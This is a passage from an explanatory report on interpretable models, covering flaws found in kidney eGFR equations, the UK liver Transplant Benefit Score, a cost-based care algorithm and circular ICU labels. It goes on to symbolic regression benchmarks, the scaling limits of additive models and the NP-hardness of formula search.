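| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
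| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation is not clearly more accurate. For Black participants, the error is about the same size as before but in the opposite direction, and for everyone else it is larger. The gap between the two groups' errors also grew from 3.2 to 7.5. The case for the change therefore depends largely on which mistake does more harm. An estimate that is too high can delay care for a failing kidney. The task force also had to consider whether a medical formula should treat race as biology.

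The 55-year-old man now gets an eGFR of 19.1 whatever his race, so he can join the waiting list. In 2022 the US transplant network barred hospitals from using race-based estimates for this purpose, and from January 2023 it required them to restore the waiting time that Black candidates had lost. The Associated Press reported that more than 14,300 candidates had gained waiting time by March 2024, about two years on average.

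The new equation has had mixed effects on diagnosis. It lowers the estimated number of US adults with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million, because most people's eGFR goes up. In a multiethnic European cohort, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found more kidney disease among participants of African descent after the change, but no gain in diagnostic accuracy. *Urological impact of race-free estimated glomerular filtration rate equations* notes that Europe's federation of clinical laboratories opposes the new equation. A blood test for another substance, cystatin C, gives estimates that don't depend on ancestry, but it costs more and many laboratories don't offer it.

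The race term was public, and laboratories often printed two results on the same report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. For two decades most kidney specialists considered the term a correction that improved accuracy. Critics later came to see it as a barrier to treatment.

### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

The UK's Transplant Benefit Score is harder to read. Since March 2018 it has ranked most adults waiting for a liver from a donor who died of brain death. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists its inputs, which are 16 facts about the patient, such as age, sodium and bilirubin, and six about the donor. For each available liver, a computer estimates how long each patient would live with it and without it:

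score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both estimates stop at five years, or 1,826 days. Each comes from a survival model of a standard type. The model starts from the survival curve S₀(t) of a baseline patient, which gives the chance of still being alive after t days, and adjusts it for the actual patient:

S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(s)

The formula multiplies each weight by the patient's difference from the baseline and adds the results to get s. A positive s lowers the curve. The area under the curve up to day 1,826 is the expected number of days alive. The patient with the largest difference between the two areas gets the first offer.

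### Why cancer seemed to prolong life

For its first three years, the score rarely allocated livers to patients with liver cancer. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) report in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that cancer patients were 58% more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or become too ill. To find out why, the researchers simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then added cancer and changed nothing else. Adding a single small tumour roughly doubled the model's estimate of survival without a transplant, so the patient seemed to need a liver less.

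This is as implausible as the asthma rule, but no weight in the formula had the wrong sign. The score used separate models for patients with and without cancer, each with its own baseline. NHS Blood and Transplant describes the original non-cancer baseline as a 51-year-old man with a bilirubin level of 62, and the cancer baseline as a 57-year-old man with a level of 22 and one tumour. Adding cancer to a patient's record switched the model, which changed the starting curve and all the weights at once. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the fault therefore did not show in the coefficients and could be found only by simulating patients.

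Transplant doctors disagreed about how to interpret the result. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) replied to the critics in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the reply says that young cancer patients have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify giving some of them lower priority, but it doesn't explain why adding a tumour to an otherwise identical patient should lengthen the patient's life.

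NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS), updated the weights and baseline curves on 4 October 2022, five months before the letter by Attia and colleagues appeared. Its own monitoring had already shown that cancer patients were missing out. In April 2025, patient charities were still asking whether the update had worked, in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025).

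### The complaint about younger patients

A patient group objected to the five-year limit in 2015, before the scheme began. In a response that Narayanan and colleagues quote, the group argued that the limit would undervalue transplants for the young. Suppose a new liver would give a 30-year-old another 30 years of life and a 65-year-old another 12. The score counts neither patient's life after year five, so the younger patient's extra 18 years don't affect it. The developers had chosen five years because that was the longest period they had data for.

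Doctors in Edinburgh later modelled the effect using records of 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit. The older and younger groups had equally severe liver disease on average. These are the medians:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Expected days with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

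With a transplant, both groups' expected survival is close to the maximum of 1,826 days, so this part of the calculation hardly affects the ranking. The score mostly measures who is expected to die soonest without a transplant, although its developers adopted it to consider survival after the operation as well.

Someone reading the weights for age might well approve of them, because older people tend to die sooner. The problem is in the target, which counts days of life within five years, although the stated aim is to give livers to those who would gain most. The patient group found this problem by reading the plan, without seeing any curves.

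The complaint became widely known through Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had been on the list since July 2021. According to Narayanan and colleagues, she learned of the score by accident, and health-service staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. She then found a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison, one of Attia's co-authors, and used it to see how age affected the result. The *Financial Times* published her story in November 2023.

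BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60, up from about 40 days before the scheme. The gap had grown fourfold, not the wait. The chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant replied that livers were scarce and that the service had to prevent deaths on the waiting list. The president of the British Transplantation Society said that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another.

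This defence is reasonable if the purpose is to prevent deaths on the waiting list, but the evidence that the scheme does so is not entirely clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list in the years before the scheme, and 6–12% did so in the years since. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme has saved lives, but suspect that sharing livers nationally, which began at the same time, may explain some of the benefit.

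A formal review produced a draft report in September 2025. *NLOS*, a response from PSC Support, a charity for people with a disease of the bile ducts, quotes the draft's main recommendations: a simpler score that measures need, no use of age as an unadjusted variable, an appeals process, and a calculator that patients can use. Manas (2025) announced in the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026 that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written the 2023 letter about cancer patients. At the start of 2026, the health service was preparing to replace the score, but the official policy still ranked patients by it, with age among the inputs.

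### When the target is the flaw

The commercial algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 had a similar fault, because it predicted the cost of care instead of illness. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for extra care, and 17.7% of them were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this share would rise to 46.5% if equally sick patients had the same chance of qualifying.

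The formula was secret, but publishing it might not have helped. Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year on each chronic illness of a White patient and $1,600 on each illness of a Black patient. A model that predicts costs well would then give the same score, $8,000, to a White patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five. Its curve for past spending would rise steadily, as anyone would expect, and it would not need race as an input, which the real algorithm did not use either. A panel looking for disparities in such curves could easily find none, as the Münster readers found none in theirs.

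Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem from the patients' scores, costs and medical records, and didn't need the formula. They calculated that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients in this larger group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to combine cost with measures of health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

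### Labels that copy an input

Reading an additive model *can* expose a bad target when the target is calculated from the inputs by a formula. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) showed this in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, using measurements from 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim, Germany.

One prediction target was the liver part of the SOFA score, which rates liver failure from 0 to 4. Staff calculate it from bilirubin alone. A level up to 1.2 milligrams per decilitre scores 0, up to 1.9 scores 1, up to 5.9 scores 2, up to 11.9 scores 3, and anything higher scores 4. A model given bilirubin can therefore predict the score just by learning these cutoffs.

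Hagmann and colleagues look for such circular labels in two steps. They fit additive models to different sets of features and pick the simplest one that fits almost perfectly. Then they add the other features and check whether their curves go flat. Fit is the share of the variation in the target y that the predictions μ account for:

D² = 1 − Σ(y − μ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average of the target, so a model that always predicts the average scores 0%.

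| Target | Defining feature | Fit without it | Fit with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver score | Bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney score | Creatinine and urine output | 25% | 95% |
| Sepsis | Suspected infection | 6% | 98% |

Without bilirubin, the model used all four of the other features. When bilirubin was included, the bilirubin curve rose in steps at the thresholds of the official definition, and the curves for the other four features became flat.

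The sepsis result is odder because the model did not use the SOFA score, although the official definition requires a score of at least 2 as well as a suspected infection. In these data, only 522 of the 28,122 observations with a suspected infection had a SOFA score below 2, so suspected infection alone almost determined the label. The definition counts an infection as suspected when doctors give antibiotics and take blood cultures. A model trained on such labels could therefore appear to perform very well while mostly repeating what the doctors already suspected.

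Circular labels are also a problem for black boxes. A neural network that Hagmann and colleagues trained on 43 features predicted the liver score with 97% accuracy. When they withheld bilirubin, the network predicted a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about the same as always predicting 0. An additive model fitted to the network's predictions showed that the network depended on bilirubin.

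The method works because the variables used in the definition are columns in the table, so the model can reconstruct the definition and display it. In the cost algorithm, the score should have predicted illness, so even a perfect reconstruction of cost would have been wrong. Hagmann and colleagues also knew each definition in advance. A reader who didn't might take a perfectly fitting curve as a sign of a very good model.

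### From noticing a flaw to correcting it

| Rule | How long people could see it | What exposed the problem | What led to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race term in kidney equations | 22 years, 1999–2021 | Arguments about its basis and its effect on patients | Public criticism and a task force of two national organisations |
| Longer predicted survival with liver cancer | Four and a half years, but only by running the models | Outcomes by patient group, then simulation | The scheme's own monitoring |
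| Five-year limit in the liver score | More than ten years, from 2015 at the latest | A patient group reading the plan, then a patient with a calculator | Complaints, press coverage and a formal review |
| Cost as the target | The developer knew the target from the start | Illness compared by race at equal scores | An outside audit that the manufacturer repeated |
| Circular sepsis labels | Seven years, from the 2016 definition to 2023 | Curves and fit of additive models | No correction by an institution reported |

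Only the circular labels were discovered through the curves of an additive model. The people who challenged the race term had read a published multiplier, and those who challenged the five-year limit had read a description of the target. Their objections required knowledge that the formulas don't contain, about muscle, access to transplants, or how long a young person might live.

A readable formula is easy to edit once a committee agrees that a term is wrong. In May 2023, after discussions in its monitoring committee, NHS Blood and Transplant set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the non-cancer models, although the term was statistically significant. No such weight sets the five-year limit, so correcting it requires longer follow-up data or a different aim, and the health service has to decide which patients will wait longer as a result.

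Even smaller changes can stall after they are agreed. PSC Support, citing the draft review, reports that adjustments to the liver scheme had not been made more than five years after the responsible groups agreed on them. The charity asked for computer systems that could keep up with such changes, and for the outstanding ones to take effect without waiting for the new score.

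## Have interpretable formulas exposed wrong rules in science?

Symbolic regression, the automatic search for a short formula that fits the data, has rediscovered known laws and proposed new formulas. Cases in which someone read such a formula and caught a serious mistake are harder to find. Science should be the most likely place to find them, because physicists have read formulas for centuries and have more ways than doctors to prove one wrong.

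### How the search works

The user chooses which operators the formulas may contain. If the user leaves out sine, for example, the program can't find a formula for a wave. The program stores each formula as a tree. In the tree for a + bx, the plus sign branches to a and to a multiplication sign, which branches to b and x. This tree has five nodes, and the number of nodes is a common measure of a formula's complexity.

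Most programs then imitate evolution. They start with random formulas, keep the ones that fit best, and make new ones by changing a node or swapping branches between two trees. They set the constants by ordinary curve fitting. Other programs try every short formula in turn, or use a neural network trained on many pairs of formulas and datasets to write a formula for new data. A language model can also plan the search, as in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), where the evolutionary program PySR builds the formulas and fits their constants.

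To penalise length, Ling, Cun and Chen (2026), in *InsightSR*, minimise this total:

mean squared error + λ × number of nodes

The number λ is the price of a node. The formulas of different lengths that PySR returns form a curve of error against complexity. A person can look for the point where extra nodes stop helping much. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, use a score for this, and pick the formula where it is highest:

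score = −(change in the logarithm of the average error) / (change in complexity)

### A perfect fit that is impossible

Suppose someone measures a cup of tea every ten minutes in a room at 20 °C and reads 90, 62, 46 and 36 °C. Four candidate formulas for the temperature after t minutes are:

| Formula | Nodes | Average error | Prediction after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.5 | 1 | 17.5 °C | 58.5 °C |
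| 85.2 − 1.78t | 5 | 4.5 °C | −21.6 °C |
| 20 + 70e^(−0.05t) | 8 | 0.3 °C | 23.5 °C |
| 90 − 3.6t + 0.09t² − 0.001t³ | 13, when factored | 0 °C | −18 °C |

The last formula fits perfectly and would rank first on the score above, because an error of zero counts as an infinite improvement. A reader can reject it without another measurement. As t grows, −0.001t³ outweighs the other terms, so the tea becomes colder than the room within 50 minutes and colder than absolute zero within 100. The third formula is Newton's law of cooling, in which e^(−0.05t) shrinks towards zero and the tea settles at 20 °C. In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) use the same law to show this danger. The polynomial they fitted to the first 35 minutes of cooling predicted later temperatures below that of the room.

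Checking the units would not have helped here, because fitted constants can have units of their own. A temperature and a time can't be added, but if 3.6 means 3.6 degrees per minute, then 3.6t is a temperature. Constants can convert every other term in the same way. The check is strict only if the user limits which units the constants may have.

Some wrong formulas also look harmless. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that x² and x² + log x are indistinguishable in slightly noisy data when x is large. At x = 100, the formulas give 10,000 and about 10,005, but at x = 0.1 they give 0.01 and about −2.29. A reader can see the logarithm in the formula, but has to know what should happen near zero to tell whether it belongs there.

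### Gravity from thirty years of orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used NASA data on the real positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The data covered 1980 to 2013 in 30-minute steps. They trained a model on the first 30 years and kept the last three for testing.

They began with a neural network because a direct search for a formula would have taken far longer. The network computes a force between each pair of bodies, adds up the forces on each body, and divides by a number that it learns for that body, which plays the role of mass. PySR then looked for a formula that reproduced the network's forces, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It tested more than 100 million expressions. The one with the highest score was Newton's law of gravitation:

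F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

Here **r** is the line from one body to the other, r is its length, and G is a constant.

The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted after several months. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error in the mass estimates also fell from 9.1% to 1.6%.

This result confirmed a known theory and exposed no wrong rule. The researchers also helped the program a good deal by building in Newton's second and third laws, assuming that forces work the same way everywhere and in every direction, and choosing coordinates that suited the problem. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs such prior knowledge, and say that scientists should treat the resulting formulas as candidates for further experiments.

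### A new formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues had earlier tried the method on a problem without a known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to predict how dense the matter around a halo is from the halos nearby. The researchers trained a neural network on 215,854 halos from a simulation and turned it into a formula for the excess density δ around halo i:

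δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, the sum runs over the neighbours j, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists designed by hand.

The formula fits well, and parts of it make sense, since heavy neighbours count for more and distant ones for less. Cranmer and colleagues call the other differences from the hand-designed formula "very interesting, and less clear", and left a detailed interpretation for later.

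In this formula, a neighbour whose mass Mⱼ is zero still adds to the sum unless C₄ is also zero. That looks wrong, since a neighbour without mass should contribute nothing. But the simulation has no massless halos, and we can't tell from the formula alone whether C₄ is a mistake or represents matter spread too thinly to count as a halo.

When the researchers withheld the masses, they got a similar formula that used the relative speed of two halos instead. They think speed acts as a proxy for mass, because a heavier halo pulls its neighbours in faster. A readable formula makes such a substitution easy to see. The substitution also made the formula less accurate, with an error of 0.120.

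The best evidence for the formula comes from halos it had not seen. Cranmer and colleagues hid the densest 20% and repeated the whole procedure:

| | Error on the training halos | Error on the hidden dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula did worse than the network on data like its training data, but much better on other data. This is an advantage of short formulas, although all the halos came from the same simulation. If that simulation models dark matter wrongly, the formula has learned the same mistake.

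### A calcium rule for blood pressure

In medicine, La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, searched the health records of 1,200 patients for signs of treatment-resistant hypertension, which is high blood pressure that persists despite several drugs. Such patients should have a test for a treatable hormone disorder that doctors often miss. The program found a model with six features, whose weights add up in log-odds:

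| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| More than one visit while on three or more blood-pressure drugs | 1.33 |
| Average systolic pressure above 128.6 | 0.95 |
| Variation in yearly visits while on two drugs | −0.52 |
| Typically at least 1.25 visits a year while on four or more drugs | 0.49 |
| More than 40 mentions of hypertension in the notes | 0.42 |
| Highest calcium level above 10.1 mg/dL | 0.40 |

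The calcium rule surprised La Cava and colleagues, so they investigated it. Patients with resistant hypertension had 4.4 times the odds of a high calcium reading, and high readings were more common among patients who had spent longer on thiazide diuretics, blood-pressure drugs that can disturb calcium levels. An overactive parathyroid gland can also raise calcium and is associated with high blood pressure. They concluded that the rule was useful and kept it.

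Inspection worked here roughly as its advocates hope. A reader noticed an odd term and checked it against data, which the Münster readers mostly could not do with three minutes per term. But if calcium is partly a sign of which drugs a patient takes, the rule could fail in a hospital that prescribes different ones. The count of mentions in the notes also depends on how much doctors write. The model did about as well on patients from clinics it had not seen, but those clinics belonged to the same health system.

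The six terms also don't show what the model lacks. The model wrongly flagged some patients with heart failure or chronic kidney disease. A larger linear model gave such patients lower scores because it used kidney tests and diagnosis codes for heart failure. The small model had a PR-AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.90 for a black box made of many decision trees. La Cava and colleagues warn that restricting a model's size does not guarantee that doctors will find it intuitive.

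Interpretable formulas have rarely exposed wrong rules in science so far. *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare* (Ferguson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes symbolic regression as largely overlooked in medicine.

### How often does a program find the right formula?

Nobody knows the right formula for a new problem, so researchers test programs on data generated from known formulas. SRBench, a widely used benchmark from 2021, includes physics equations from Richard Feynman's lectures and 14 equations from a textbook by Steven Strogatz. Once it was published, developers could tune their programs to its problems, which made later comparisons less fair. Kahlmeyer and colleagues therefore keep the 1,000 formulas in their test secret. Users receive only data points, in shuffled order, and send back their answers.

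Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, wrote 239 problems for language models. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) compares a newer neural method with PySR on older collections. These are some of the results:

| Test | Method | Right formula found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Feynman equations | PySR guided by a language model (Ling and colleagues) | 95% |
| 14 Strogatz equations | PySR | 43% |
| 14 Strogatz equations | *MOSAIC-SR* | 64% |
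| 1,000 secret formulas | PySR | 29% |
| 1,000 secret formulas | Four other programs | 0–5% |
| 111 rearranged physics equations | Best language-model method in 2025 | 32% |
| 128 equations with invented terms | Best language-model method in 2025, by field | 10–28% |

Studies differ slightly in which formulas they count as right. Kahlmeyer and colleagues accept a formula that differs from the true one by a constant factor or offset. Shojaee and colleagues use a language model to judge whether two formulas match once their constants are ignored. Its judgments matched those of human judges on 94.6% of 130 problems.

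Longer formulas are much harder to find. On the Feynman equations, PySR found nearly all the formulas with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. Noise in the data also reduces accuracy. Ling and colleagues' method predicted accurately on 97% of problems with clean data, but on only 37% at the highest noise level they tried.

### Discovery or memory?

A language model may have memorized the Feynman equations. Given variables named mass and velocity, it can output the textbook formula without using the data. In *LLM-ACES* (2026), the language model Qwen3-32B exactly recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations, and its errors fell almost to zero after a few attempts. This suggests recall, because a gradual search would normally improve more slowly. Replacing the variable names with anonymous symbols removes the hint without changing the data.

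Shojaee and colleagues use three other defences against memorization. They rearrange known equations, for example turning a formula for energy in terms of mass into one for mass in terms of energy. They add invented but plausible terms to known equations. They also ask language models to guess the formula without any data. The guesses were right for at most 7% of the rearranged equations and almost never for those with invented terms, so memory alone explains few of the successes. These tests used small models that newer ones have surpassed, and a larger model may remember more.

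*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the laws of physics so that a model that reproduces the textbook law gets the wrong answer. It has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, and the model has to run its own simulated experiments. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) adds empirical laws from real scientific data.

A new equation can still be made of familiar terms. Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, tested a simple program on 129 problems with invented terms. The program used no scientific knowledge and combined terms from a fixed list that included powers, exponentials and sines. It beat the published results of the language-model methods, and adding a language model's suggestions to the full list hardly changed its score. A method can therefore succeed on these problems without using scientific knowledge,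 though success does show that it did not copy the whole formula.

### Formulas that fit and are still wrong

The same experiment shows that a good fit is weak evidence that a formula is right. The simple program's formulas came within 1% of the true values on nearly all test points in 77.7% of the problems, but only 19.8% of its formulas had the right form. By this measure, at least 74% of the formulas that fitted well were wrong. The true share may be lower, because Yao and colleagues counted a formula as right only if a language model approved it ten times out of ten.

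They also tested the formulas on data outside the training range and required a much closer fit both inside and outside that range. Only 39.5% passed. Shojaee and colleagues found that every method they tested made larger errors outside the training range, and that methods that found the right form more often also predicted better outside that range.

Other methods show an even wider gap between fitting the data and finding the right formula. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), the most accurate method reached 66% numerical accuracy on invented physics problems but found the right form of the equation in under 3% of them. On the Strogatz equations, PySR and the newer method in *MOSAIC-SR* fitted the data equally well, but one found the right formula much more often.

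All these wrong formulas are readable, but the benchmarks don't measure whether a physicist reading one would notice the mistake. They therefore provide no detection rate to compare with the results of the planted-flaw experiments. They do show that a short formula with a tiny error is weak evidence of a law.

### Why physics has more checks

A physicist can often reject a formula before collecting more data by checking it against known physics. A formula for cooling tea has to end up at room temperature. Gravity has no preferred direction, so a formula for gravity that changes when the solar system is rotated is wrong. Programs that search for formulas can apply some of these checks during the search. Ling and colleagues use a language model to work out the units of each variable and discard formulas whose units don't match. Kahlmeyer and colleagues describe AI-Descartes, which uses an automated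 theorem prover to test whether a formula follows from established theory.

Such checks favour formulas that agree with what scientists already believe, which is a problem if the belief is wrong. Newton's law of gravitation has sensible units, symmetries and limits, and people read it for almost two centuries without seeing a flaw. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than the law predicted, and Einstein's general relativity explained the difference in 1915. Measurements exposed the error, and the formula helped because its predictions were precise enough for the measurements to contradict.

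A hospital risk model has few of these safeguards. Log-odds have no units, and each weight can take whatever units cancel those of its feature. No symmetry requires a pattern from one hospital to hold in another. Experiments are rarely an option either. To test the asthma rule directly, a hospital would have to withhold intensive care from people with asthma.

In medicine, clinical guidelines provide some reference points for checking a model. *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* argues that doctors need to see, in physical units, where a model changes its behaviour so that they can compare those points with the guidelines. La Cava and colleagues similarly suggest replacing their blood pressure cutoff of 128.6 with 130. Comparing thresholds with guidelines can catch an absurd threshold, but not confounding by treatment, which can itself create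 a jump in risk exactly at the guideline's threshold.

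## How far do additive and symbolic models scale?

The asthma rule came from a table with 46 features, and the formula for gravity needs only two masses and a distance. On bigger problems, an additive model or a formula may be less accurate than a black box, have too many parts for anyone to read, or use inputs that mean nothing on their own.

### How much accuracy do additive models lose?

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reported that their additive models were about as accurate as the best black boxes they tried. Their readmission data were much larger than the pneumonia table, with 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing. These are the AUCs:

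| Method | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many averaged trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs had the highest AUC on pneumonia and was 0.0002 below the highest on readmission. Much of its lead over logistic regression on pneumonia seems to come from the shape of its curves. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided each continuous feature into ranges, such as ages 76 to 79. When the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

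Comparisons on more datasets are less favorable. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks, kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks, and ran 16 methods on them. They rank the methods by Elo rating, as in chess, with a random forest on default settings fixed at 1,000. A method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets.

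The EBM's rating was 1,292, below LightGBM, a boosted-tree program (1,532), and the best neural network (1,569), but well above linear models (919) and somewhat above a tuned random forest (1,201). The 240-point gap means LightGBM should beat the EBM on about four datasets in five. These ratings are for weighted averages of many tuned versions of each method, and such an average may no longer be a readable sum of curves. With default settings, the EBM's rating was 1,202.

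The rating counts wins, however small, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a user would lose. The results for individual datasets vary widely:

| Task | Measure | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | Best single method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| Repayment of home-equity credit | AUC | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Credit card default | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
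| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | AUC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| Health risk in pregnancy | Log-loss (lower is better) | 0.784 | 0.557 | 0.461 | 0.405 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | Error | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Protein structure | Error | 5.14 | 4.23 | 3.38 | 2.91 |

On diabetes and credit, using the EBM loses almost no accuracy, and the differences on diabetes are well within the uncertainty. On wing noise, its error is 80% larger than the best method's. The EBM also does clearly worse at predicting risk in pregnancy, so it can lose accuracy on medical data too.

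One possible reason is that an additive model with pairs can't represent a pattern that depends on three features at once. Suppose an alarm goes off when an odd number of three switches are on, and each switch is on half the time. Even if you know the positions of any two switches, the chance of an alarm is still 50%, so every curve and heat map is flat and the additive model does no better than random guessing. A decision tree with three levels of forks gets every case right.

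Missing pairs may matter more in practice. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model with a term for every pair of features, and it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on 300 datasets. Terms for three features took too much computation to use widely, and they didn't seem to help much in early experiments. The accuracy gap between EBMs and black boxes may therefore come partly from the pairs that an EBM leaves out. But including every pair would make the pneumonia model harder to read, because it would have 1,035 heat maps.

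Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested how models perform on cases unlike their training data. They cut a connected region out of each of 40 datasets, trained on the rest and tested on the missing region. An automatic search made the regions progressively harder. Their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. This is a real advantage, but the relationship between features and target stayed the same in the missing region. The experiment therefore doesn't cover changes to that relationship, such as when a hospital stops giving asthmatics intensive care.

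Black boxes have improved too. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables, so it can take the rows of a new table and predict without further training. Erickson and colleagues found that such models led on small datasets. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN scored 0.854 on average over 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost. Small datasets are also where additive models had held up best against neural networks, as Doohan, Kook and Burke found when they reviewed published comparisons in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025). They call the loss of accuracy from using additive models modest for many tables, which fits the benchmark results better than the claim that there is no loss.

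### More terms than anyone can read

A table with p features has p(p − 1)/2 possible pairs, or about 7.8 million for the 3,956 readmission features. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, so if each feature has a curve, only about 500 terms can be pairs. The physicians in Münster took nearly three minutes per term. At that pace, reading the whole readmission model once would take about 210 hours, or more than five working weeks.

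Caruana and colleagues still call the model intelligible, based on the top six terms for each of three patients. The model gave the first patient a 93% risk of returning. Four of the six terms counted earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past year, and the other two were for an antibiotic and a heart drug. The second patient's risk was about the same, and all six terms were for drugs, several of them for cancer. These lists make medical sense, and a doctor could compare them with the patient's notes.

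The second patient's six terms add up to only 1.54 in log-odds, but raising the average risk of 8.9% to 93% takes about 4.9, so about two thirds of the increase comes from terms that the paper doesn't show. The paper also says that the six terms triple the odds of readmission, but a sum of 1.54 multiplies the odds by about 4.7, which suggests that log-odds are easy to misjudge even for people who build these models.

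Caruana and colleagues accept that experts can't carefully examine every term of a large model, and suggest sorting the terms by importance. Usually a few terms matter a lot and most matter very little. But a harmful rule may affect only a few people. For example, a term might lower the log-odds by 1 for one patient in 200 and hardly change anyone else's. Its average effect is about 0.01, so sorting by average effect would rank it far below a term that shifts every patient by 0.1. Yet it would cut a 10% risk to about 4% for the patients it applies to, who might then be sent home. Sorting by the largest effect on any single patient would rank this term higher. They list that measure as one option and recommend combining several.

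A developer can also build a smaller model, but Koike shows that accuracy trades off against the number of components a person has to inspect. Dropping weak features also has the drawback seen in the COMPAS data, where the sparser model was just as accurate but had an almost flat race curve.

### Why the best formula is hard to find

A short formula is easy to read, but a program has to find it first. With ten features to choose from, there are about 43 billion ways to write a formula with five operators, where each operator is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. With 46 features, there are about 400 trillion. Many are duplicates, such as a + b and b + a, but each extra operator still multiplies the number of candidates.

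Clever programming probably can't remove this difficulty. Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* that searching for a formula this way is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Their proof takes a problem already known to be hard, finding whether some numbers, each used as often as needed, can add up to a given total, and turns it into a search for a formula.

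In one example, the puzzle is whether 44 can be written as a sum of 6s, 9s and 20s. The proof turns this into a table with one row, in which the features are x₁ = 6, x₂ = 9 and x₃ = 20 and the target is 44. Formulas can use only addition. The formula x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₁ + x₃ has no error, so the answer is yes. If the target is 43, no formula fits exactly, so the answer is no. A program that always found the best formula quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known method does this for long lists of large numbers.

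Real programs can also use constants, so x₁ + 37 would give 43 immediately. Virgolin and Pissis rule out this shortcut by adding a second row in which every feature and the target are 0. An exact formula must fit this row too, so any constant added to the sum must be 0, and the puzzle is as hard as before. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, reached the same conclusion by representing all possible formulas as one large network and relating the search to a known hard problem about networks.

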